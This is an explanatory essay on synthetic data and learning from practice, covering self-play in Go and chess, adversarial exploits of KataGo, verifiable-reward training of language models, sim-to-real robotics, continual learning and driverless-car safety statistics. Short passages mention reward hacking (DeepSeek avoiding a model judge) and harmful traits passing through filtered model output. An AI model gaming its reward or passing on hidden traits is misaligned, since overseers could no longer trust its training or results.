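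The model that writes the data and the model that learns from it share a starting model when a developer fine-tunes a model on its own selected answers, or on the output of another version of the same base model. They normally do not share one when a developer pretrains a new model from random parameters on web pages that include another company's output. When they do, a developer who filters the data for harmful content may still pass on a harmful trait, so it also helps to know which model wrote the data and to test that model's behaviour.

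## Learning from practice in games, checked problems and simulators

Checking a model's output can keep mistakes out of the next model's training data, and it can also help a system learn from practice. The system attempts a task, an external check scores the attempt, training uses the score to adjust the system's parameters, and the system moves on to a harder task.

### Why the score has to come from outside

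By the data-processing inequality, a model's output cannot contain more information about the world than its parameters and prompt. The rules of a game, a set of software tests and a robot's real surroundings are outside the model, so a score from them can add information. Even in arithmetic, where the rules already determine every answer, a score provides new information to a learner that doesn't have time to work out every answer itself.

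If an attempt passes with probability p, the result provides on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The last column of the table shows how often eight attempts at the same task would all get the same score. Under the common scheme that subtracts the average score, the model learns nothing from such a group.

| Chance of passing | Information per attempt | Eight equal scores |
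|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 92% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 43% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.8% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 92% |

A model gets the most from tasks it passes about half the time, so the tasks have to become harder as it improves.

### Self-play in board games

In a two-player game, a program can get a steadily harder task by playing against itself. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind built AlphaZero this way and described it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). They gave it the rules but no human games. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats four steps:

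1. Before each move, the program explores 800 continuations. The network's outputs direct this search towards promising moves.
2. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the result.
3. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the share of the search that each move received, and its estimates towards the actual result.
4. The adjusted network plays the next games, so its opponent has improved too.

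Suppose the network gives a good move a probability of 10%, but the search spends 400 of its 800 continuations on it. The training target for that move is then 50%. The network learns to predict the search's result without searching, so the next search starts from better guesses.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. It played 24 million games of shogi and, over 13 days, 140 million games of Go. In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 and lost six.

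### Gaps in superhuman Go programs

In self-play, a program meets only the positions that its own style of play leads to. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses outside those positions in KataGo, a freely available program that learned Go mainly through self-play and plays better than any human. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), they used reinforcement learning to train an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

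The adversary did not play Go well in general. Its main strategy was to let KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. People can learn the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help.

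Rings like these probably seldom arise when KataGo plays itself, because neither side tries to build them, so millions more self-play games would add few examples. The obvious repair is to add the missing positions to the training data. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), then trained a new adversary against each repaired program.

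| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions with rings that people had constructed | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new adversaries | 81% |
| A transformer in place of the usual convolutional network | 78% |

Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most successful new attacks were variations on the ring. The repaired programs seem to have learned about particular rings but not a general rule for when a ring is in danger. The third result makes it unlikely that the convolutional design is the only cause.

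Playing against an adversary that can practise without limit against a fixed copy of KataGo is an unusually demanding test, and KataGo still beats people who play normally. But Go is one of the most favourable settings for practice, because it has exact rules, a perfect simulator and a clear result. Even so, KataGo's training left a weakness that an amateur could exploit.

### Problems with answers a program can check

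Language models can practise on mathematics and programming because a computer can check the results. The best-known account is *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers took a pretrained model and, without showing it any worked solutions, had it write out its reasoning and an answer to each problem. A program checked the answer against the known one or ran the model's code on tests. The model earned reward for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. The researchers avoided using another model to judge the reasoning because they worried about reward hacking.

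The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the released version, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on several thousand readable solutions, then added further training stages.

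Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), counting a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was correct. The trained models did better than the models they started from when each had one attempt per problem, but the starting models often overtook them when both had many. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

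An example with two problems shows how both results can hold:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

After training, the model is far more reliable on problem A but no longer tries the unusual approach that occasionally solved problem B. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. Training on a stronger model's solutions did let models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

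One reply is that a model allowed many attempts can succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses include the right one 23% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if another model judged its reasoning correct too. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems however many attempts they allowed. But guessing cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a random guess almost never passes the tests.

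Other replies concern the training itself. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on varied problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt. Lifan Yuan and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They invented functions that rearrange letters, gave them meaningless names and taught a model each one. After reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, the model could also solve some that combined more than two. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not have this effect.

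The evidence fits both sides if the effect of training depends on the tasks and on how long it lasts. Short training on familiar kinds of problem mainly makes existing ability more reliable, while longer training on problems that require new combinations can extend it. Greater reliability is valuable even without new ability, because a model that is right once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right.

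### Generated tasks for agents

Agents that operate business software also need practice, but companies can rarely share their systems and records. In *Synthesis Through Simulation* (Ghosh, 2026), a language-model agent creates records by working in simulated business systems. If the rules of an airline's system forbid changing a certain ticket, the system rejects the change, so it can't produce an invalid record. All the records in ten such systems satisfied the rules. The values in individual fields matched their target distributions with an average score of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. In the airline system, agents that could see the design of the database but had to plan around it failed 82% of the time.

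Matching each field separately does not guarantee realistic combinations. Generated records could contain the right shares of business travellers and cancellations, but too many business travellers who cancel. The scores also measure only the records, not the performance of agents trained on them.

A developer can generate tasks that target an agent's weaknesses. If the agent handles bookings for one passenger but fails when two passengers share a booking, the next batch can consist of shared bookings, with a program to check the final state of each record. *AutoSynthData* (Esakkiraja, October 2026) introduces the software company ServiceNow's system for generating training data for business agents.

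### Practice problems with uncertain answers

Many questions have no single answer that a program can mark as right. A doctor or a football scout, for example, has to judge how likely each possibility is from a few observations. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) generated training examples for such judgements in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They had a language model write scenarios about sport, health care and general topics, then turn each one into a probabilistic program, which specifies how likely each situation is and how likely each observation is in that situation.

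Suppose a player is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of winning any match, or weak, with a 40% chance. She wins two matches and loses one. The probability of this sequence is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if she is strong and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 if she is weak. The probability that she is strong is therefore 57%, and her chance of winning the next match is 63%.

The real programs did such calculations over many possible values and produced a probability for each answer from 0 to 100. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned small language models to reproduce the whole set of probabilities. The models did not practise by trial and error, but their training answers still came from a calculation outside them. These are the results for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters:

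| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's average answers about sport (R²) | 0.509 | 0.775 |
| Average error in estimating real quantities | 29.0 | 23.3 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 60.0% | 61.2% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy on MMLU | 0.281 | 0.112 |

Training on only the average of each set of probabilities helped less. A model trained only on sport also improved on the health scenarios. Part of the large improvement in the last row is possible without this training, because adjusting the untrained model's temperature reduced the gap to 0.100. With the same adjustment, the trained model reached 0.069.

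Exact calculation cannot correct a program's assumptions. If the language model wrongly assumes that a strong player wins 80% of her matches, the program will still give a wrong probability. This also makes it hard to interpret the finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, matched the programs' answers less closely than the untrained Llama model did. Gemini may have reasoned badly or made different assumptions. The agreement with people's answers is better evidence that the programs' assumptions were sensible, at least for sport.

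### Physical skills and the gap between simulator and reality

A physical robot would take years to learn by trial and error and would break many parts, so developers often let it practise in a simulator. Liu and David (2026) describe the main difficulty, the gap between simulator and reality, in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*. Simulators often simplify or leave out friction, air resistance, lighting changes and sensor delays. A system can learn to depend on these simplifications and then fail on a real machine.

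Domain randomisation is a common remedy. The developer varies the simulator's settings at random during training, so that reality is more likely to fall within the range the system has practised on. Visual randomisation changes things such as lighting, textures and backgrounds, and dynamics randomisation changes physical properties such as mass and friction.

If a robot holds an object weighing 1 newton between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least 1/(2μ) newtons to stop it slipping, where μ is the coefficient of friction.

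- If the simulator always sets μ to 0.5, the robot can learn to press with exactly 1 newton. It will drop a real object with a μ of 0.4, which needs 1.25 newtons.
- If μ varies from 0.3 to 0.8, the robot can learn to press with 1.67 newtons, which is enough for every object in the range. It may crush a fragile one.
- If the robot has a memory, it can start gently, notice whether the object slips and adjust.
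- A real object with a μ of 0.2 needs 2.5 newtons, which is outside anything the robot practised.

OpenAI tested the method on a five-fingered robot hand in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). The researchers used about 100 years of simulated experience to train a network to turn a block to requested positions. The real hand typically reached 13 positions in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck. A network trained without randomisation typically reached none.

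*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) automated the choice of simulator settings. Training started in one fixed simulation, and a program widened the range of sizes, masses, friction and other properties whenever the network did well enough at the edge of the current range. The network had about 13,000 years of simulated practice. An ordinary program worked out which faces of the cube to turn, so the network had to learn only the finger movements. The real hand finished 60% of attempts when the solution needed 15 turns of a face, and 20% when it needed 26. The 20% figure comes from only ten trials, so the true rate is very uncertain.

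The network worked on a real hand even though no simulation matched that hand exactly. But it needed thousands of simulated years to learn one skill, and even then it usually failed the hardest version. Seven years later, Liu and David still treat the gap between simulator and reality as the key challenge in this kind of training, and driving simulators have the same problem.

### Practice inside a learned world model

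Engineers wrote the simulated physics for OpenAI's hand, but a system can also practise inside a world model that learned from recordings. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained an agent called Dreamer 4 this way to play the video game Minecraft. From about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, the world model learned to predict the next frames after each mouse or keyboard action, and the agent learned to imitate the players. The agent then practised inside the world model, where a component also trained on the recordings scored its progress.

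The agent first played the real game when the researchers tested it. Over 1,000 one-hour games, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven games. Finding diamonds takes more than 20,000 actions, and no earlier agent had done it from recordings alone.

Both the world model and the score used in this practice came from the recordings, so the practice could not add facts about Minecraft that the recordings lacked. It let the agent work out better ways to act on what they contained, much as AlphaZero's search finds moves that the rules already imply. If the world model had wrongly predicted that a wooden pickaxe can break diamond ore, the agent could have practised that mistake indefinitely without discovering it.

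### Sutton's case against synthetic data

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks developers should rely much less on prepared data of any kind. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), he and David Silver argue that human data can take systems only so far, because it does not contain discoveries people have yet to make. They expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own actions. The rewards would come from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks, rather than a person's opinion of an answer. One of their examples is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

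In August 2026 Sutton called synthetic data "just a big mistake" on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he appeared with Javed, his former student and company co-founder. Their main argument is what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents just as complex. A simulator is a small program, so they argue that it leaves out almost everything, such as the wear in a robot's motors. Sutton's hardest case is other people's minds. He wanted to know what his hosts were thinking as they discussed investment, and he couldn't have learned that from a simulator.

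Javed added that people have to decide which synthetic data is worth generating. To train a drone to fly by echolocation, a developer would first need experts who knew what the data should look like. Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, objected that several driverless-car companies had trained mainly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had built those simulators, compared them with real driving and corrected them repeatedly. He accepts that practice in a simulator is useful, but wants agents to learn the simulator from their own experience so that they can correct it themselves.

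The disagreement is partly about what to call synthetic data and what to call experience. AlphaProof's 100 million proofs are synthetic data by the usual definition, since a program produced them, but Silver and Sutton count them as experience because the system produced them by acting and getting responses from a proof checker. Their objection applies most strongly to data that has not been tested by anything outside the generator.

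The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data …* gives several replies to Sutton's view. One is that models do not collapse when synthetic data accumulates alongside human data, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues found. This addresses a different worry, because a model can avoid collapse and still lack information that its data leaves out. A more relevant reply is that mathematics and code have answers a computer can check. The researcher Andrej Karpathy defends language models more broadly, comparing them to ghosts distilled from human writing, which need not learn as animals do.

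The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. DeepSeek's results support him, because its model could begin to practise only after pretraining on human text had taught it to solve some of the problems. Random text would almost never solve a competition problem, whereas AlphaZero could start from nothing because random play produces useful results.

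Sutton also doubted on the podcast that anyone had built a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, did this in 2019 for board games and Atari games. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans with abstractions it discovered for itself, is harder to refute. Dreamer 4 is only partly what he wants, because it learned its simulator from human play and never corrected it using its own play.

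In mathematics, programming and games, the case for generated practice is much stronger than Sutton allows. A correct proof or a win in practice is a real one, because a proof checker or a Go board is not a small copy of something larger. Progress also depends less on human choices, since programs can generate problems and adjust their difficulty. But the big world hypothesis applies even to Go, which has about 10^170 legal positions. No network can store the right move for each, so it has to approximate, and KataGo's approximation failed on rings of stones.

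For physical skills, both sides are partly right. OpenAI's robot hand shows that a robot can learn a usable skill in a simulator that leaves out a great deal, provided the simulator's range covers the properties that matter for the task. Someone has to know which properties matter, and only trials on the real machine can reveal any they missed. This supports Javed's point about engineers, though automatic randomisation takes over some of their work.

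Sutton is most clearly right about individual people. Zhang and colleagues' model came close to people's average answers to puzzles about sport, so generated data can help a model predict how a group will judge a well-defined question. But the model could not have predicted whether the investors in front of Sutton liked his company, because that depended on facts about them that were in no training data. An agent in his position would have to ask them and watch how they responded.

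## How experience is kept, shared and lost after training

If an assistant asked an investor what she thought of a company, her answer would not normally change the model's weights. Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before they release it (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*). Even telling a model that it did a good job does not change them, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The model can use the investor's answer while it remains in the prompt, but it retains nothing from the conversation afterwards. A later model can learn from the conversation only if somebody records it and uses it for training.

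A deployed model therefore does not accumulate experience. After a hundred million conversations, it has learned no more from them than a fresh copy has. The developer's logs of those conversations do accumulate, but only a later model can learn from them.

### Four ways to keep a lesson

Suppose a technician tells an AI assistant that the valve on a certain pump closes anticlockwise, unlike most valves. There are several ways the assistant could still have this information a month later.

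The developer can add the conversation to the training data for a later model. If that model learns the fact, every copy will have it in its weights for as long as the model is used. But one mention in an enormous training set may not be enough for the model to learn it, and the technician has to wait for the new model. When developers have a lot of new data, according to Dohare and colleagues, they most often discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. With 20 trillion old tokens and 100 billion new ones, they have to process 201 times as much text as the new data contains. Retraining a large language model this way can cost millions of dollars.

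The assistant can instead write a note, which software saves and adds to later prompts when it seems relevant. Most chat services now have some memory of this kind, according to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*. A note lasts until someone deletes it, and anyone can correct it in seconds. Storing it takes almost no resources, but each time it is needed, the software has to find it and the model has to process it again. If the technician asks about a leak without naming the pump, the search may miss it. Notes also work better for facts than for skills such as recognising a failing pump from its sound.

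A third option is to keep the whole record in the prompt. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the argument that this could make weight updates unnecessary. If employees need six months to become productive, perhaps a model could keep a record of six months' work in its context. A system that processes 100,000 tokens per working day would have about 12 million after six months. In a standard transformer, each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so attention would take about 120 times as much computation per token as it did after the first day. Developers can compress the stored values for earlier tokens, but this may lose details such as the direction of a valve. The model can use the record only if someone keeps it and includes it in the prompt.

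Finally, the system can update its weights during use. The information then takes up no room in the prompt and lasts until later updates overwrite it. Each update requires running a training step, and if every user's model learns separately, the provider has to store each user's weight changes. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM software architect, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that people trust models partly because fixed weights make them behave consistently from day to day. Even benign fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, so the results of a safety test might no longer apply after the weights are updated.

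### How a new task overwrites an old one

Weight updates during use can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins a network's performance on an earlier one. This can happen even in a model with two weights. Suppose such a model predicts how many hours a delivery will take. Its prediction is the first weight for a village delivery and the sum of both weights for a city delivery. Village deliveries take one hour, city deliveries take three, and both weights start at zero.

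| Training so far | First weight | Second weight | Village prediction | City prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villages | 1 | 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Then the city | 2 | 1 | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Then villages again | 1 | 1 | 1 hour | 2 hours |

Both weights contribute to the city prediction, so training on the city raises them equally and makes the village prediction worse. Weights of 1 and 2 would fit both kinds of delivery, but 2 and 1 fit the city examples just as well. If the developer keeps alternating between the two tasks, the error halves in each round, and the weights approach 1 and 2.

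Developers sometimes mix old examples into new training, a remedy for forgetting called replay. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that replay becomes harder as models gain experience, because they have more to rehearse.

Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting is in large models. *Transformer* describes it as just as inevitable as in the tiny networks of 35 years ago. But developers train language models in several stages on very different data, and *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that this could not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one. Larger networks forget less, partly because the updates for different tasks interfere less with one another. Retraining the last layer can also restore some of the lost performance, since the early layers often keep information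 about an old task. Forgetting therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and experiments on small models may exaggerate how much large models forget.

### Networks that stop being able to learn

A network that trains for a very long time can also become worse at learning anything new, which Dohare and colleagues call loss of plasticity. They gave networks a long series of tasks made from ImageNet. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, then tested it on 200 new ones. The tasks did not become harder, so any lasting fall in the scores would mean that the network was learning less well.

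The networks scored up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, those with ordinary training did little better than a linear model, and some did worse. In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt, and most of the units in its network had become dormant.

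The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary training:

1. The program scores each unit by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights, and keeps a running average.
2. Now and then it selects the unit with the lowest score. In one experiment, it replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates.
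3. It gives this unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect on the network's output at first.
4. It leaves the new unit alone for a set number of updates, because a unit with outgoing weights of zero would otherwise have the lowest score and be replaced immediately.

Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn throughout the ImageNet tasks. In a test that added image classes five at a time, an ordinary network was 5% less accurate after all 100 had been added than one retrained from scratch. Continual backpropagation eliminated this loss. According to the paper's abstract, only methods that keep adding variety preserve plasticity indefinitely. But a simple penalty on large weights also kept networks learning for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks, so random replacement may not always be necessary.

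### Sutton's claim that forgetting is curable

Richard Sutton, one of the paper's authors, claims that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to Sequoia Capital's summary of his podcast interview with Khurram Javed. The 2024 experiments do not support this claim because they did not measure forgetting. When the researchers added new image classes, they deliberately kept training on the old ones too.

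Jučas (2025), in *Evaluating Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks Trained with Continual Backpropagation*, found that networks trained with continual backpropagation forgot significantly more than those trained with any of the four methods he compared it with, including ordinary training. This is a bachelor's thesis and the result needs confirmation, but the scoring rule makes it plausible. During a long run of village deliveries, a unit that responds only to city deliveries outputs zero. Its score falls towards zero, so the program is likely to replace it, and the network then loses what it had learned about city deliveries.

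Three modified versions, one of which resets only some of a unit's weights, forgot less and lost little plasticity. Jučas also describes a method by Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, that uses a similar score to protect the most useful weights from change. The ideas behind continual backpropagation may therefore help with forgetting, but the evidence falls well short of showing that forgetting can be cured. Sutton and Javed have also set themselves a harder problem than most researchers. Their company, Oak Lab, wants algorithms that learn "without storing or replaying data", according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s …*. That rules out the simplest remedy for forgetting, which is to replay old data.

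### Teaching language models new facts and skills

In the delivery example, changing only the second weight would have taught the model about the city without affecting the villages. Lin and colleagues applied this idea to a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They replaced part of the network with a memory of a million slots, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. When the model learns a new fact, training changes only the 500 slots that the model uses heavily for that fact but seldom for ordinary text.

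Researchers taught a model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and measured its score on a separate set of questions before and after. The score fell by 89% when training could change every parameter and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added parameters. It fell by only 11% with sparse updates, which change a small fraction of the model's parameters, and the model learned the new facts as well as it did with the other two methods.

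A smaller replication, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026), found more of a trade-off. The researchers trained a 500-million-parameter model on medical exam questions. Sparse updates raised its score by 2.5 percentage points and barely changed its other abilities. The usual methods raised the score more but clearly damaged those abilities.

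Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. The same model serves as the teacher, with a worked example in its prompt, and as the student, which answers without the example. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token of its answer towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own answers, its behaviour changes less than if it had to copy an expert's. A model with 7 billion parameters learned three skills in turn (using software tools, answering science questions and medical reasoning) and kept the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training moved on to the next.

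The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its pretraining. One of the indirect questions was which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Every detail correct | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
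| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Putting the article in the prompt still worked best, although a real search would not always find the right article. Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and still caused some forgetting. It also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion parameters.

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that process images and text on five recent tasks in turn, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. They found that standard reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own output, caused catastrophic forgetting. Several earlier studies had suggested that reinforcement learning largely avoids forgetting, but Luo, Wang and colleagues suspected that the tests in those studies were too familiar or too narrow.

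Many such methods penalise a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, but they measure the change on the new task. In the delivery example, this would penalise changes to the city predictions, which need to change, and leave the village predictions unprotected. Luo and colleagues prove that the change on the old task is what limits the damage:

fall in average score on the old task ≤ B√(HD/2)

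Here B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average difference between the old and new probabilities for each token on the old task (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For answers of 200 tokens with scores from 0 to 1, if D is 0.0001, the score falls by at most 0.1. Measuring D requires data from the old task, so the researchers' method instead discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. They report that it consistently reduced forgetting.

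Transformer reported that the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Published results fall well short of a satisfying solution. They cover a few skills or about a thousand facts, mostly on small models, while an assistant that learned at work would have to absorb corrections for years. Companies may have better methods than they publish.

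### Averaging what copies have learned

Geoffrey Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, argues that digital systems can share what they learn in ways brains cannot. Thousands of identical copies of a model can train on different data and average their weight changes, so each copy benefits from all the data. He thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. A brain's knowledge depends on its own peculiarities, so a learner has to go through what Hinton calls the "slow and painful process" of imitating a teacher's outputs.

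Two copies of the one-weight steering model show how averaging works. Both start with w = 1 and use a step size of 0.1.

- The first copy trains on the original example, an offset of 2 with a correct turn of 3, which raises its weight by 0.2 as before.
- The second copy trains on an offset of 1 with a correct turn of 2. Its output is 1, so the error is 1 and the change is 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1.
- The average change is 0.15, and both copies now use w = 1.15.

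A single model that trained on both examples at once would have taken the same step. This equivalence depends on averaging after every step. If each copy first trained until it fitted its own example, the two copies would reach weights of 1.5 and 2, which average to 1.75, but the best weight for both examples together is 1.6.

Developers routinely use this method, called data parallelism, to train large models. They put copies of the model on many groups of chips, give each copy different examples and average the changes after each step. Hinton's argument is sound for this stage. Averaging lets a model process far more examples in a day, although it does not help the model learn more from each one.

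The copies must have the same design and start from the same weights for averaging to work. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights in succession. The weights 1 and 1 give the same outputs as −1 and −1, but their averages are 0 and 0, so the averaged model outputs zero for every input. Averaging two networks that learned the same skill separately can fail in a similar way.

Something also has to collect the changes, average them and send the result back. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full set of changes is 200 gigabytes. Chips in a data centre can exchange this much quickly, but sending it over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take more than four hours.

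The weights of deployed copies are normally fixed, so there are no changes to average. If the copies learned separately and shared the results, private details could end up in a model that everyone uses, and hostile users could teach it bad behaviour. Conversations also seldom contain a reliable correct answer to train on. Some products do share changes in a limited way. For example, Google has trained its phone keyboard's word prediction by combining updates computed on users' phones, a method called federated learning.

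More often, deployed copies send logs to the developer, who trains a new version centrally and replaces every copy with it. Assistants can also share notes, even if they run on different models. If the technician's company keeps its notes in a common file, every assistant with access to it can use the fact about the valve the same day.

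## Judging reliability from experience, with driverless cars as the case

A driverless-taxi company can use its fleet's logs to train the next version of its software, and also as evidence that the current version is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how many miles the cars have driven, how often they have failed, and how closely future driving will resemble the driving in the logs.

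### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A long run without failures is therefore evidence against large values of p. At the usual standard of 95% confidence, we reject any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value we cannot reject satisfies

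(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a brake has worked 300 times out of 300, the rule of three lets us be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 1 in 100.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, treating each mile as a trial. They started from the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. If one person died during the test, the company would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and if two died, about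 578 million.

Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far more driving, because it requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If driverless cars' true death rate were 20% lower than people's, a company would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that the cars were safer. More frequent events, such as reported injuries, require much less driving. These injuries occurred 77 times per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars matched the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish a car's safety before it went on sale.

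The rule works only if the software and the mix of situations stay the same. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives new software every eight weeks. Each version covers 40 million miles, so even if nobody dies, the upper bound on its death rate is 7.5 per 100 million miles, about seven times the human average. The company may have good reasons to expect a new version to drive like the old one, but it cannot confirm this from the old version's miles.

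The mix of situations matters just as much. If one mile in 1,000 is in heavy rain, a record of 275 million miles without a death includes only 275,000 in heavy rain. The upper bound on the death rate in heavy rain is then about 1,090 per 100 million miles, a thousand times the bound for all miles. The record is therefore a poor guide to how safe the cars would be in a much rainier city.

### Replayed and interactive simulation

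Kalra and Paddock suggested simulation as one way to supplement road tests. In August 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, which contrasts two kinds of simulation.

In a replayed, or open-loop, simulation, all other road users repeat what they did in a recording. Suppose a car in the recording follows 20 metres behind the Waymo car, both travelling at 15 metres per second. In the replay, new software slows the Waymo car to 10 metres per second. The car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the Waymo car four seconds later. A real driver would almost certainly have braked, so this crash is not evidence of a fault in the new software.

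In an interactive, or closed-loop, simulation, other road users react to what the software does, so it can practise by reinforcement learning. But the results depend on how well the simulator models people. If simulated drivers brake after half a second and real ones take a second and a half, a real car moving at 15 metres per second travels 15 metres further before it starts to slow. The simulation will then miss some rear-end crashes.

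In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera images and matching lidar data, the distances that the cars measure with lasers. Engineers can rerun a recorded drive with different steering or braking, rearrange the road and the traffic, or describe new weather in words. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Genie 3 learned from a very wide range of videos, so Waymo's model can generate scenes that no Waymo car has encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The announcement includes many sample scenes but no measurements of how accurately the model reproduces real sensor readings or the movement of traffic.

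The same announcement mentions "billions of miles" of virtual driving. By August the company was writing of "tens of billions", without making clear whether this was a total or a weekly figure. Neither number can be used as road mileage in the rule of three. A billion simulated miles without a death would put the upper bound at 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles, but only for the simulator's streets, weather and drivers, which differ from real ones.

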